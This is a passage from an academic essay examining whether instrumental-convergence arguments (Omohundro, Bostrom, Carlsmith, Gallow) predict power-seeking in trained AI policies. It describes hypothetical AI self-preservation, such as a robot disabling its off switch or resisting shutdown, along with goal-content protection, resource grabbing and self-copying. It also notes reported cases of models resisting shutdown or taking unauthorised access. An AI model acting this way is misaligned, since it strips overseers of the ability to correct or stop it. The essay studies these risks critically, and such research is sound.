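# Whether Instrumental Convergence Predicts Power-Seeking in Trained AI Policies

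## The argument that capable AI will seek power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share certain instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. Staying in existence, having money and being free of interference help with nearly any final goal, so nearly any capable agent has some reason to want them. Many researchers therefore predict that advanced AI systems will try to gain and keep power, including power over the people who built them, even if nobody designed them to want it.

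The prediction that capable AI will seek power originally came from reasoning about idealised agents that choose the best means to a given goal. Developers now train AI systems, which strengthens some behaviours and weakens others without anyone writing a goal into the system. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far the original reasoning applies to trained systems.

The usual illustration is a robot that fetches coffee. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell supposed that fetching coffee is the robot's only directive. The robot cannot fetch coffee when it is off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. This incentive follows from the directive and that fact, without anyone having given the robot a wish to live. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that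 models the situation as a game between a human who can press the switch and a robot that can disable it, likewise derives the incentive from maximising expected utility, without assuming a built-in instinct.

The incentive depends on the directive. Russell's proposed remedy is a robot that aims to realise human values but is unsure what they are. Such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a human who reaches for the switch is probably about to prevent something that humans do not want.

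### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first stated the argument in full in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008. By a "drive" he means a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He argues that such a system will have drives to improve itself, to protect itself, to acquire resources and use them efficiently, and to protect its utility function, the rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how much the system prefers it.

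In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) applied the argument to a robot built only to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any action that allows this scores very low by the robot's own standard. Omohundro expected the robot to resist, to break into other machines and copy itself, and to steal resources, since space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, and said it made no difference whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The argument depends heavily on this definition, which assumes that the system has a goal and chooses the best means to it, and so leaves open whether a particular trained network is an intelligent system in this sense.

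*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) separates two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a machine could be very good at all of these and want only to calculate decimals of pi or count the grains of sand on an island. Because the thesis is about what is possible, it gives us reason not to assume that a clever enough machine would come to want sensible things, but we can't use it to predict what any actual machine will want.

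The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to make prediction possible all the same. Bostrom holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and concludes that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He names five:

- **Self-preservation.** If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do more for it by still being around.
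- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is more likely to serve its present final goals later if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. For software that can copy itself or switch bodies, Bostrom thinks this matters more than the survival of any one copy.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
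- **Resource acquisition.** With mature technology, an agent could put matter, energy and computing power to work for almost any goal.

Bostrom notes exceptions to most of these instrumental goals. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent whose goals others can inspect might deliberately change them to make its promises credible. An agent that arrives after rivals have taken the available resources may find nothing worth acquiring. But even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. One that maximises expected utility and wants exactly 32 paperclips could use them to keep rechecking its count, as long as gathering them had no downside and it had no better option.

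He also dislikes the word "drive". An agent pursues an instrumental goal, in Bostrom's sense, because it believes the goal serves some further end, and only for as long as it believes this. Most people file a tax return for this kind of reason. Filing averts trouble that would get in the way of many of their other aims, but nobody feels an urge to do it. A habit that training has instilled can instead persist after it has stopped being useful, or fail to appear where it would be useful.

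In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an analysis written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) treats all five items as ways for an agent to increase its power, meaning its ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

Bostrom's sentence conflates two claims, as the philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow (*Instrumental Divergence*) and David Thorstad (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026) observe. For power, the *value claim* is that having it would help an agent achieve most final goals. The *pursuit claim* is that, for most final goals, an agent with that goal will try to gain or keep power.

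### What depends on the prediction

Many AI failures involve no power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People could get badly hurt, but they can notice and fix the fault, and the system does nothing to stop them. Carlsmith compares the usual kind of technological disaster to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup. A power-seeking system would resist repair. For this reason, Carlsmith regards power-seeking as the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

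Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. They concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power (science, hacking, military strategy), make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and understand the effects of gaining power over people. He gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
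|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, over $1 trillion in all | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
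| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He warns against relying on these figures. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

Thorstad points out that the third and fourth premises are the ones defended mainly by appeal to instrumental convergence. Defenders of the fourth argue that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and defenders of the third argue that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Carlsmith's figures put the probability of the two premises together at 26 percent. If the reasoning from goals to power-seeking does not carry over to trained systems, both premises lose their main support, although people might still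 build power-seeking systems on purpose. Thorstad also notes that the pursuit claim, as it stands, is too weak for the argument. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few pursue control over everybody else, so the argument must show that agents would seek power to an extreme degree.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false for the systems people actually build. Training presumably selects strongly against any power-seeking that the trainers can see, and he allows that it might also instil habits of thought that steer a system away from power-seeking plans altogether.

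### How developers make a current model

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In a chatbot or a coding agent, the policy is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The system writes by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. When it acts as an agent, it also writes commands that other software carries out.

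Training usually has three stages, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) bases its analysis of AI risk on the first and last.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Each prediction gets an error score, which is high if the network gave the actual next token a low probability. A training program then takes a gradient step. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. The weights θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L is the list of its slopes (one for each weight) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For example, if the network gave the correct token a probability of 20 percent, the standard error score would be the negative logarithm of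 that probability, about 1.61. After one step, the probability might be 21 percent and the score 1.56. Developers repeat this process a vast number of times.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, applies the same calculation to text showing the behaviour the developers want, such as helpful answers to questions. The network could previously continue any kind of document, and after this stage it reliably writes as an assistant would.

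In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the network makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying examples. Each attempt, or episode, ends with a reward, a number that scores how well it went. The reward may come from human judgement, in which case people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences and then does the scoring. Or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the designer does not specify how the system should carry out the task. The training program adjusts the weights so that behaviour that earned high reward becomes more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific assessment of that name, improvements in capability increasingly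 come from the stages after pretraining.

A gradient step changes only the network's weights. The training program uses the reward to calculate those changes, and the network does not read it as an instruction. Developers have no separate place in the network to enter a goal. If a network comes to contain something that works like a goal, many small weight changes produced it, each based on how the network behaved on particular examples.

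### The inference in five steps

With this much in place, the argument that a trained AI system will seek power goes as follows:

1. The system has ends.
2. It takes the best available means to its ends.
3. Gaining or keeping power is such a means for most ends.
4. Training yields a system of this kind: it has ends, it takes the best means to them, and its ends are among those that power serves.
5. So the trained system will seek power.

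Omohundro and Bostrom argue mainly for the third step and describe agents for which the first two hold. The fourth is a claim about machine learning, and their arguments leave most of it open. Ngo and colleagues give a usable test for part of it. In their terms, a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether the behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Some systems, such as PlaNet, are built to do this. PlaNet has separate learned models of its surroundings and of reward, which it uses to generate many possible sequences of actions, predict where each would lead and estimate the reward. Ngo and colleagues write that it is an open question how far a policy consisting of a single network does something equivalent inside its weights. Bales and colleagues report a disagreement on this point. Carlsmith thinks that pursuing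 goals is so useful for complex tasks that training may produce it without developers intending it, while the researcher Eric Drexler holds that people can build highly capable systems that have no goals in the relevant sense.

The word "most" in the third step also needs care, because it refers to all possible goals, and training does not select from those at random. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with observing that the argument depends on whether power would serve the goals future systems actually have, which may not be typical.

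Two small experiments show why behaviour alone does not settle whether the fourth step holds. Carlsmith describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI rewarded one team for staying hidden and the other for finding it. Both teams learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, though neither was rewarded for touching them. The argument predicts this, but Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning was involved. Bales and colleagues recount another experiment, in which a system trained to gather apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields. It kept picking them up when moved to a place without monsters, where an agent that wanted shields only as protection would have stopped. Either the system had come to want shields for their own sake, or it had no ends in the sense of the first step and was repeating behaviour that training had strengthened.

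The next section covers steps 1 and 2 through rational-choice explanation, which explains or predicts an act as the best available means to the agent's ends, given its beliefs. The two sections after that cover step 3. The first is about whether seeking power is worthwhile when the goal is unknown, which is where the value claim and the pursuit claim diverge, and the second is about attempts to make the step precise with theorems. Three sections then cover step 4: the move from optimal policies to trained ones, what gradient training strengthens, and the conditions under which a trained model has a reason to seek power. Step 5 is a prediction about behaviour. The evidence on it comes from experiments with reinforcement learning and from cases in which models resisted shutdown or took access that nobody had authorised, and the verdict on the prediction comes after both have been covered.

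## What rational-choice explanation assumes, and what justifies the assumption

The argument that AI policies will seek power assumes an agent that has goals and takes the best available means to achieve them. Social scientists have long explained the behavior of people, firms and political parties in the same way, and they have justified doing so on several grounds. Some of these grounds support predictions about situations unlike any the agent has met, while others support predictions only about familiar ones. How much of the argument applies to a trained policy therefore depends on which kind of ground justifies the assumption.

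### From ends, beliefs and options to an act

To explain or predict an act in this way, we need to know three things about the agent. We need its ends, in the form of a utility u(o) for each possible outcome o. We need its beliefs, in the form of a probability P(o | a) that outcome o will follow if the agent does a. And we need a list of the acts open to it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

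EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × u(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × u(o₂) + …

The prediction is that the agent will do whichever act has the highest expected utility.

Suppose a courier with a parcel to deliver can either leave now or first go back for a spare tyre. She gives on-time delivery a utility of 1, late delivery 0.6 and no delivery 0. She believes that if she leaves now, she has an 80 percent chance of arriving on time and a 20 percent chance of a puncture that prevents delivery. If she fetches the spare, she puts the chances at 50 percent on time, 45 percent late and 5 percent never.

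- Leave now: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80
- Fetch the spare: 0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.77

So she leaves without it. If she minded lateness less and gave late delivery a utility of 0.8, fetching the spare would score 0.86 and she would go back. In both versions, the spare tyre is a resource that raises the chance of the parcel arriving at all from 80 to 95 percent, but whether she fetches it depends on the details of what she wants.

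Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the assumption for agents that make a series of choices. The agent moves through a decision tree, in which some forks are its own choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities, until it reaches a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice, and so determines the probability of each outcome. Tarsney assumes that there is some utility function whose expected value the agent's strategy maximizes in every tree. He calls this assumption substantive, but it concerns only how the agent chooses means and is compatible with any ranking of the final outcomes.

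For that reason, the assumption predicts nothing until someone specifies the ends, beliefs and options. If the courier drove in circles until her tank was empty, a utility function that assigned 1 to driving in circles and 0 to everything else would make this her best option. Economists usually avoid such empty explanations by fixing the ends in advance, for example by supposing that firms want profit. Defenders of instrumental convergence instead leave the ends open and look for acts that come out best under most possible ends. Because they specify so little else, their prediction depends heavily on the agent actually choosing the best means. Thorstad observes that many arguments from the value claim to the pursuit claim simply assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise them.

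### Agents that deliberate

Sometimes a rational-choice explanation is literally true. A chess player considers several moves, works out where each one leads and picks the one that gives her the best chance of winning. Her aim and beliefs are among the causes of the move. This kind of explanation extends to new situations because someone who deliberates can consider a new option the first time it appears, just as a chess player can look for the best move in a position she has never seen before.

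Organisations deliberate less than economics textbooks suggest. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, the economist Sidney Winter (2016) recalls that researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology observed large firms in the 1950s and early 1960s and found that managers mostly followed standard operating procedures and solved problems locally as they came up, rather than comparing the alternatives each time they set prices, output and inputs. Winter contrasts the all-purpose calculating ability of the economist's ideal agent with the specialised ability that experienced people have in their habits and skills. Drawing on research in psychology, he adds that highly repetitive action tends to become automatic, even if it was deliberate at first.

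A trained policy could work either way. Tarsney describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model plans how to achieve it, and the larger system carries out the plan and updates it in response to feedback. Such a system has an explicit objective and explicit steps, so rational-choice explanation applies to it literally to the extent that the plan determines what the system does. How coherently models plan is an empirical question.

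But the objective in the plan is the one the user supplied. To predict that the system will seek power the user does not want it to have, we would have to assume that it deliberates about some further end or treats that power as an acceptable means to the user's end. Training also repeats the same kinds of task many times, and in people, habit replaces deliberation under those conditions.

### Selection in place of deliberation

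Two economists, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, argued that economic theory could predict the behaviour of firms even if nobody in them calculated anything.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that economists drop the assumption that firms maximise profit. Firms that make losses disappear, so the survivors are the profitable ones, whatever reasoning their owners used. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling, although no traveller had any foresight.

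He applied the same reasoning to a rise in wages. Suppose every business owner tells a researcher that they do not adjust their workforce when wages go up. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. The average firm will therefore come to use less labour, as it would have if the owners had responded.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used similar reasoning to defend the assumption that Alchian wanted to drop. The leaves on a tree are denser where there is more sun, as if each leaf had tried to get as much light as it could. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. He doesn't do these calculations, but he would not be an expert unless he could reach much the same result in some other way. Firms likewise behave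 as if they had calculated how to maximise their expected returns, because a firm that behaved very differently would probably not stay in business for long.

As-if optimisation is behaviour that fits the pursuit of a goal because a selection process shaped it, whether or not the system reasons about that goal. Of Friedman's examples, the billiard player is closest to a trained policy. A single player improves because practice strengthens the shots that work, much as training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. So we have good reason to treat a well-trained policy as if it were optimising for something, at least on the kinds of task it was trained on, even if we don't know whether anything inside the network works like a goal.

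### How far survivors resemble maximisers

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, points out that Alchian's claim was milder than Friedman's. On Alchian's account, a firm only has to make a profit, which means doing better than its actual competitors, even if they all do badly. Selection also works only on what somebody has tried. Alchian compares improvement by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but might have to go down before it could reach the top of the mound. Training also works from the effects of slight changes, so there is no general guarantee that it will find the best policy. But a network with billions of weights may have many more ways up than a mound of rocks, and the comparison doesn't show how far from the best a trained policy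 will be.

Luck can look like skill as well. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs continued the game, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck. Luck affects training too, because an attempt that succeeds by chance still earns reward, and the training program strengthens whatever the policy did during that attempt. Much of this effect averages out over many attempts.

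Useless or harmful traits can also spread because they accompany useful ones that selection favours, which *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes as "hitchhiking".

In some markets, maximising profit makes a firm less likely to survive. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers firms large enough to affect each other's profits. Suppose two firms would each earn 10, but one can do something that cuts its own profit to 8 and its rival's to 5. Doing so makes it more likely to outlast its rival, even though it earns less. Selection favours survival, which coincides with maximising profit only in some markets. Training likewise selects policies for reward, which may not coincide with any end that power would serve.

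### When conditions change

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, responded to Friedman's claim by asking under what conditions selection would produce firms that behave like profit maximisers. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, remarks that Winter's reply is less well known than Friedman's article. In 2016, Winter wrote that his formal models of an industry had shown Friedman's conclusion to be sensitive to several assumptions that Friedman never mentioned.

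Alchian gives conventional markups as an example of the rules that firms copy from successful rivals. Suppose one firm always charges 25 percent more than a product costs to make, so it charges 10 for a product that costs 8. Suppose also that its sales fall by about 5 percent for every 1 percent rise in price. If we write ε for this sensitivity, the most profitable price is the cost multiplied by ε/(ε − 1), which here is 8 × 5/4 = 10. A second firm, in an identical market, recalculates the best price every morning and also charges 10. The two firms earn the same profit, so selection cannot favour either of them while conditions stay the same.

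If the cost rises to 12, both firms charge 15, and the markup rule still looks like optimisation. But suppose the cost stays at 8 and customers become less sensitive to price, so that sales fall by only 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in price. The best price is now 8 × 3/2 = 12, and the calculating firm charges it. The firm with the rule still charges 10 and gives up about 14 percent of the profit it could have made. An observer with a complete record of the earlier prices could not have told the two firms apart.

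Management researchers call a related problem a "competency trap". *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* explains that an organisation can learn capabilities that are especially unsuitable once its circumstances change, and then do badly because of them.

Another round of selection may eventually correct this. If someone moves the petrol in Alchian's example to a different road, the observer can predict that the travellers still moving later will be the ones on that road. Those on the old road keep going until they run out of petrol. Alchian says that his method predicts changes in the set of surviving firms, and does not imply that any particular firm will change what it does.

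Predictions of power-seeking usually concern what a particular policy will do when it meets an opportunity that its training did not include, such as a chance to copy itself to another computer. Developers can retrain the policy after seeing its response, but no selection has acted on that response the first time it occurs.

### Prediction as the justification

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a justification that requires neither deliberation nor selection. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he says we can predict what a thing will do from physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. We can also take the "intentional stance" and treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will do what best serves those wants. This is by far the easiest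 way to predict a chess computer's moves. Nobody could do it by following the currents in the computer's circuits, but a good player can often guess the moves by supposing that the computer wants to win. In Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires just means being a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts.

Friedman considered successful prediction even more important than natural selection as support for his hypothesis. Economists had applied it to countless specific problems, and experience had repeatedly failed to contradict it.

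The intentional stance applies to many trained policies. If we ask a coding agent to repair a program, we can predict much of what it will do by assuming that it wants the program to work. But this justifies the stance only as far as the predictions succeed, and two different goals can fit the same record of behavior equally well. As long as there were monsters, we would have made the same predictions about the shield-collecting system from the previous section whether we assumed that it wanted protection or shields. If a policy has never had a chance to gain power, its record may fit many goals, only some of which power would serve.

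Friedman accepted that as-if hypotheses have limits. The formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, s = ½gt², also works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof. It fails badly for a feather, and for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, which stops gaining speed well before it lands. Friedman considered a statement of where the formula works an essential part of the hypothesis. He wrote that his own hypothesis about leaves presumably holds only in certain circumstances, and that he did not know what they were or how to define them. Winter answers that a good approximation for one purpose can be a very poor theory in general, and that a good theory of the firm would explain when it is reasonable to assume profit maximisation and when it is not.

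In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argue that rational-choice theory is most successful where the environment tightly constrains choice. It works better for firms in competitive markets than for consumers, and better for parties competing for office than for voters. A firm in a competitive market must keep its costs down or close, so an economist can infer its interests from its situation without knowing its managers' psychology. A shopper with money to spare is under no such pressure and can buy on a whim with little consequence.

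Parts of training put a policy in the position of the firm. If an automatic check rewards only programs that pass their tests, we can predict a good deal about the policy from the check alone. An agent that works for days on broad instructions, with nobody scoring its individual actions, has more of the shopper's freedom. An agent that could escape human control would have even more, so the constraints that make rational-choice theory reliable would be weakest in the case that worries people most. To predict that such an agent would seek power, we would need to know that something inside it drives it to pursue its ends even without outside pressure.

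### The money-pump argument

Some researchers think that training will produce this internal consistency, because an agent without it would keep losing resources. Their standard illustration is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay one token to swap what it has for something it prefers. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). The agent starts with A and 100 tokens, and a trader makes it three offers.

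| Exchange | What the agent has afterwards |
|---|---|
| A and one token for C | C and 99 tokens |
| C and one token for B | B and 98 tokens |
| B and one token for A | A and 97 tokens |

The agent has A again and is three tokens poorer. After 33 rounds it has A and a single token.

Tarsney describes an argument that people build on such cases, citing a 2015 text by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to this argument, agents that do not maximise expected utility are open to sure losses of this kind, but optimisation penalises these losses and so eliminates them. We can therefore represent any sufficiently optimised agent as an expected-utility maximiser. If the argument worked, we could infer that a heavily trained policy chooses the best means to some set of ends without examining the network. Tarsney is sceptical of it and refers to critiques by the philosophers Elliott Thornley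 and Adam Bales.

*There Are No Coherence Theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no theorem establishes the opening claim about sure losses. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility, but not that an agent will lose anything by violating them. Thornley focuses on the axiom of completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

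An agent might have no preference between a painting and a piano, and still have none if someone adds ten tokens to the painting. It is not indifferent between the painting and the piano, because then the added tokens would make it prefer the painting. No utility function can represent its preferences, because the piano would need the same utility as the painting both with and without the tokens, yet the agent prefers the painting with the tokens. A trader might try to get the agent to swap the painting and ten tokens for the piano, and then the piano for the painting alone. The agent can protect itself by following a rule Thornley suggests, under which it never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the painting with ten tokens, it would refuse to trade the piano for the painting alone.

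The same rule stops the three-option pump. After the first exchange, the agent has C and 99 tokens. It would like to exchange these for B and 98 tokens, but it refuses because it has already given up A and 100 tokens, which it prefers to B and 98. Its preferences are still cyclic, yet it has ended up with something it prefers to what it started with. This agent takes its past choices into account, whereas the expected-utility maximiser in Tarsney's model ignores them. Any system that keeps a record of the options it has turned down could follow the rule.

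In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025), Bales similarly argues that even if we should expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it does not follow that we should expect it to act as if it maximised expected utility.

Training also penalises only the losses that happen. If a trader who exploits the circle turns up in one episode out of 10,000 and takes three tokens, the average loss is 0.0003 tokens per episode, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. A defender of the argument could reply that more capable agents will deal with a wider range of situations, and with people who look for weaknesses to exploit. This seems right, and it is a reason to expect agents to become more consistent in choices that they face often and where inconsistency causes large losses, but it is a much weaker reason to expect consistency in choices that they have never faced.

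An agent can be fully consistent without wanting anything that power would help it get. For example, it could care only about giving a certain kind of answer to the current question, and not about what happens afterwards. Such an agent would maximise expected utility but have little reason to acquire resources or to prevent people from switching it off.

### What the inference needs for new situations

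Selection during training gives us good reason to expect as-if optimisation on similar tasks, meaning that a policy will behave roughly as if it wanted whatever earned reward in training. This can support a prediction of power-seeking directly. If a policy had chances to gain unauthorised access during training, and taking them earned reward, we should expect it to take similar chances later. We should expect restraint in similar cases if the trainers penalised it for taking them.

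Where training contained nothing similar, the prediction needs a further premise about how the policy produces its behaviour. The policy might work like the firm that recalculates its price every morning, representing a goal somewhere in the network and searching for the best means to it. The search would then cover a chance to gain power like any other option. Or the policy might have only habits, which might happen to extend to seeking power, just as the markup rule happened to give the right price when costs rose. Good performance in training is evidence for the first possibility only to the extent that a policy with only habits would have performed worse.

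## When the goal is unknown, does it pay to seek power?

Even if an AI system is fully rational in the sense of the previous section, the pursuit claim does not follow from the value claim. Power might help the system, but trying to get it takes time, may fail, and means giving up other things the system could have done.

### Costs and risks

Gallow says a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he were certain to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

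An agent with a single goal can also have reason not to seek power. Gallow imagines one that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own intelligence would delay the delivery.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that the drawbacks that deter humans from seeking power would be too small to deter a superintelligent agent. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about the agent's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. This answer works better for some drawbacks than for others. We can't say how much an agent with unknown desires would mind spending an hour on something, but greater ability should shorten the work and raise the chance of success whatever the agent wants.

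### More power than what?

Whether power-seeking helps also depends on what else the agent could do. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, starts from the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it "promotes" one of its goals. The obvious definition is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition needs a baseline for comparison.

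Sharadin illustrates the difficulty with the example of an academic who wants tenure. His chance of getting it is 95 percent if he publishes regularly, 75 percent if he publishes occasionally and 0.1 percent if he never publishes. He is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance before he decides is about 91 percent. If we measured each option against that starting point, publishing occasionally would count as working against tenure, even though it gives him a far better chance than never publishing. Sharadin's solution is to always compare an option with a specific alternative. Publishing occasionally then promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

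The argument about resources also depends on which options are compared. For almost any goal, an agent does better by acquiring extreme amounts of resources than by acquiring none, but this is alarming only if those are its only options. The more dangerous claim, that extreme amounts are better than moderate ones, is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also considers a rival definition, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal. An extra dollar doesn't help the gum buyer under that definition either.

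Even if extra resources always help a little, an agent may not seek them when the attempt is risky. Suppose a dollar gives an agent that cares only about gum a 99.9 percent chance of getting it. A million dollars can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so the agent will not go after the million if the attempt carries more than a 0.1 percent risk of ending up without gum. A defender could cite Bostrom's agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips, but that agent has nothing to lose by gathering more resources.

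Open-ended goals are a harder case for Sharadin, because an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use more computers. He replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He adds that even if having extreme resources is better than having moderate ones, pursuing them may not be, since the pursuit is harder and can fail in more damaging ways. This is right as a general point, but an agent with an open-ended goal and a good enough chance of success would still have reason to pursue extreme resources.

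### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests the pursuit claim with a model of a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. The model has a finite list of possible worlds, or ways that everything could turn out. Each world has a utility, a number for how well it would satisfy the agent, and the agent maximises expected utility.

Gallow draws the agent's desires at random, giving each world a number for how much the agent likes it. Every world's number has the same expected value and is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. The numbers are independent, so learning how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

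He proves that any two acts are then equally likely to be the better one. For example, an agent with random desires that must either seize a power station or water a garden is equally likely to prefer either option. The proof covers every one-off decision, however complicated.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose each world's utility is a random number drawn from a bell curve. Act A is certain to lead to one world, while acts B and C can each lead to any of four worlds, with equal probability. The expected utility of B is an average of four random numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle, so it varies only half as much as the expected utility of A. (In general, the spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for A and 1/2 for B and C.) Act A is therefore the best of the three about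 40 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent each for B and C, and it is also more often the worst. Gallow calls this a bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

He finds two more biases in decisions that have several stages. One is towards keeping present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and can now replace its desires with new ones that will make it choose *a*. It can end up in one of three worlds: *a* with its old desires, *b* with its old desires, or *a* with the new ones. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever of the first two worlds it prefers, so it will change them only if it likes the third world best. If the values it assigns to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, it will change its desires one time in three and keep them the other two.

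The other bias is towards options that leave more choices for later. Suppose a game offers ten prizes, one a day, and ends when the agent takes one. An agent takes the first day's prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine, so on average nine in ten agents with random preferences will wait. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that make a plan at the start and stick to it, and in agents that decide again at each stage, taking into account what they will want to do later.

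Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival, better technology, more resources or greater intelligence. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, because an agent cannot easily predict what it will choose once it is more intelligent. A bias towards keeping choices can also work against survival. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because only playing can lead to further choices, an agent with random goals is more likely to play. The model assigns a random value to a world in which the agent dies, as it does to any other world, so the agent need not mind dying as most people do.

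Gallow also stresses that an act can be very unlikely even when there is a bias toward it. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. He therefore thinks his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. For instance, it isn't clear that killing all humans would leave less to chance, since the result would depend on how people fought back. It also isn't clear that killing them would leave the agent with more choices, since other agents tend to create decisions for it to make.

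### Objections to the random desires

Gallow posted a draft of his paper online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, and several readers objected to how he spreads probability over desires. Some thought an agent should value similar worlds similarly. In the model, an agent that loves a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to love a world with a million and one, and few things we would recognise as goals work like this.

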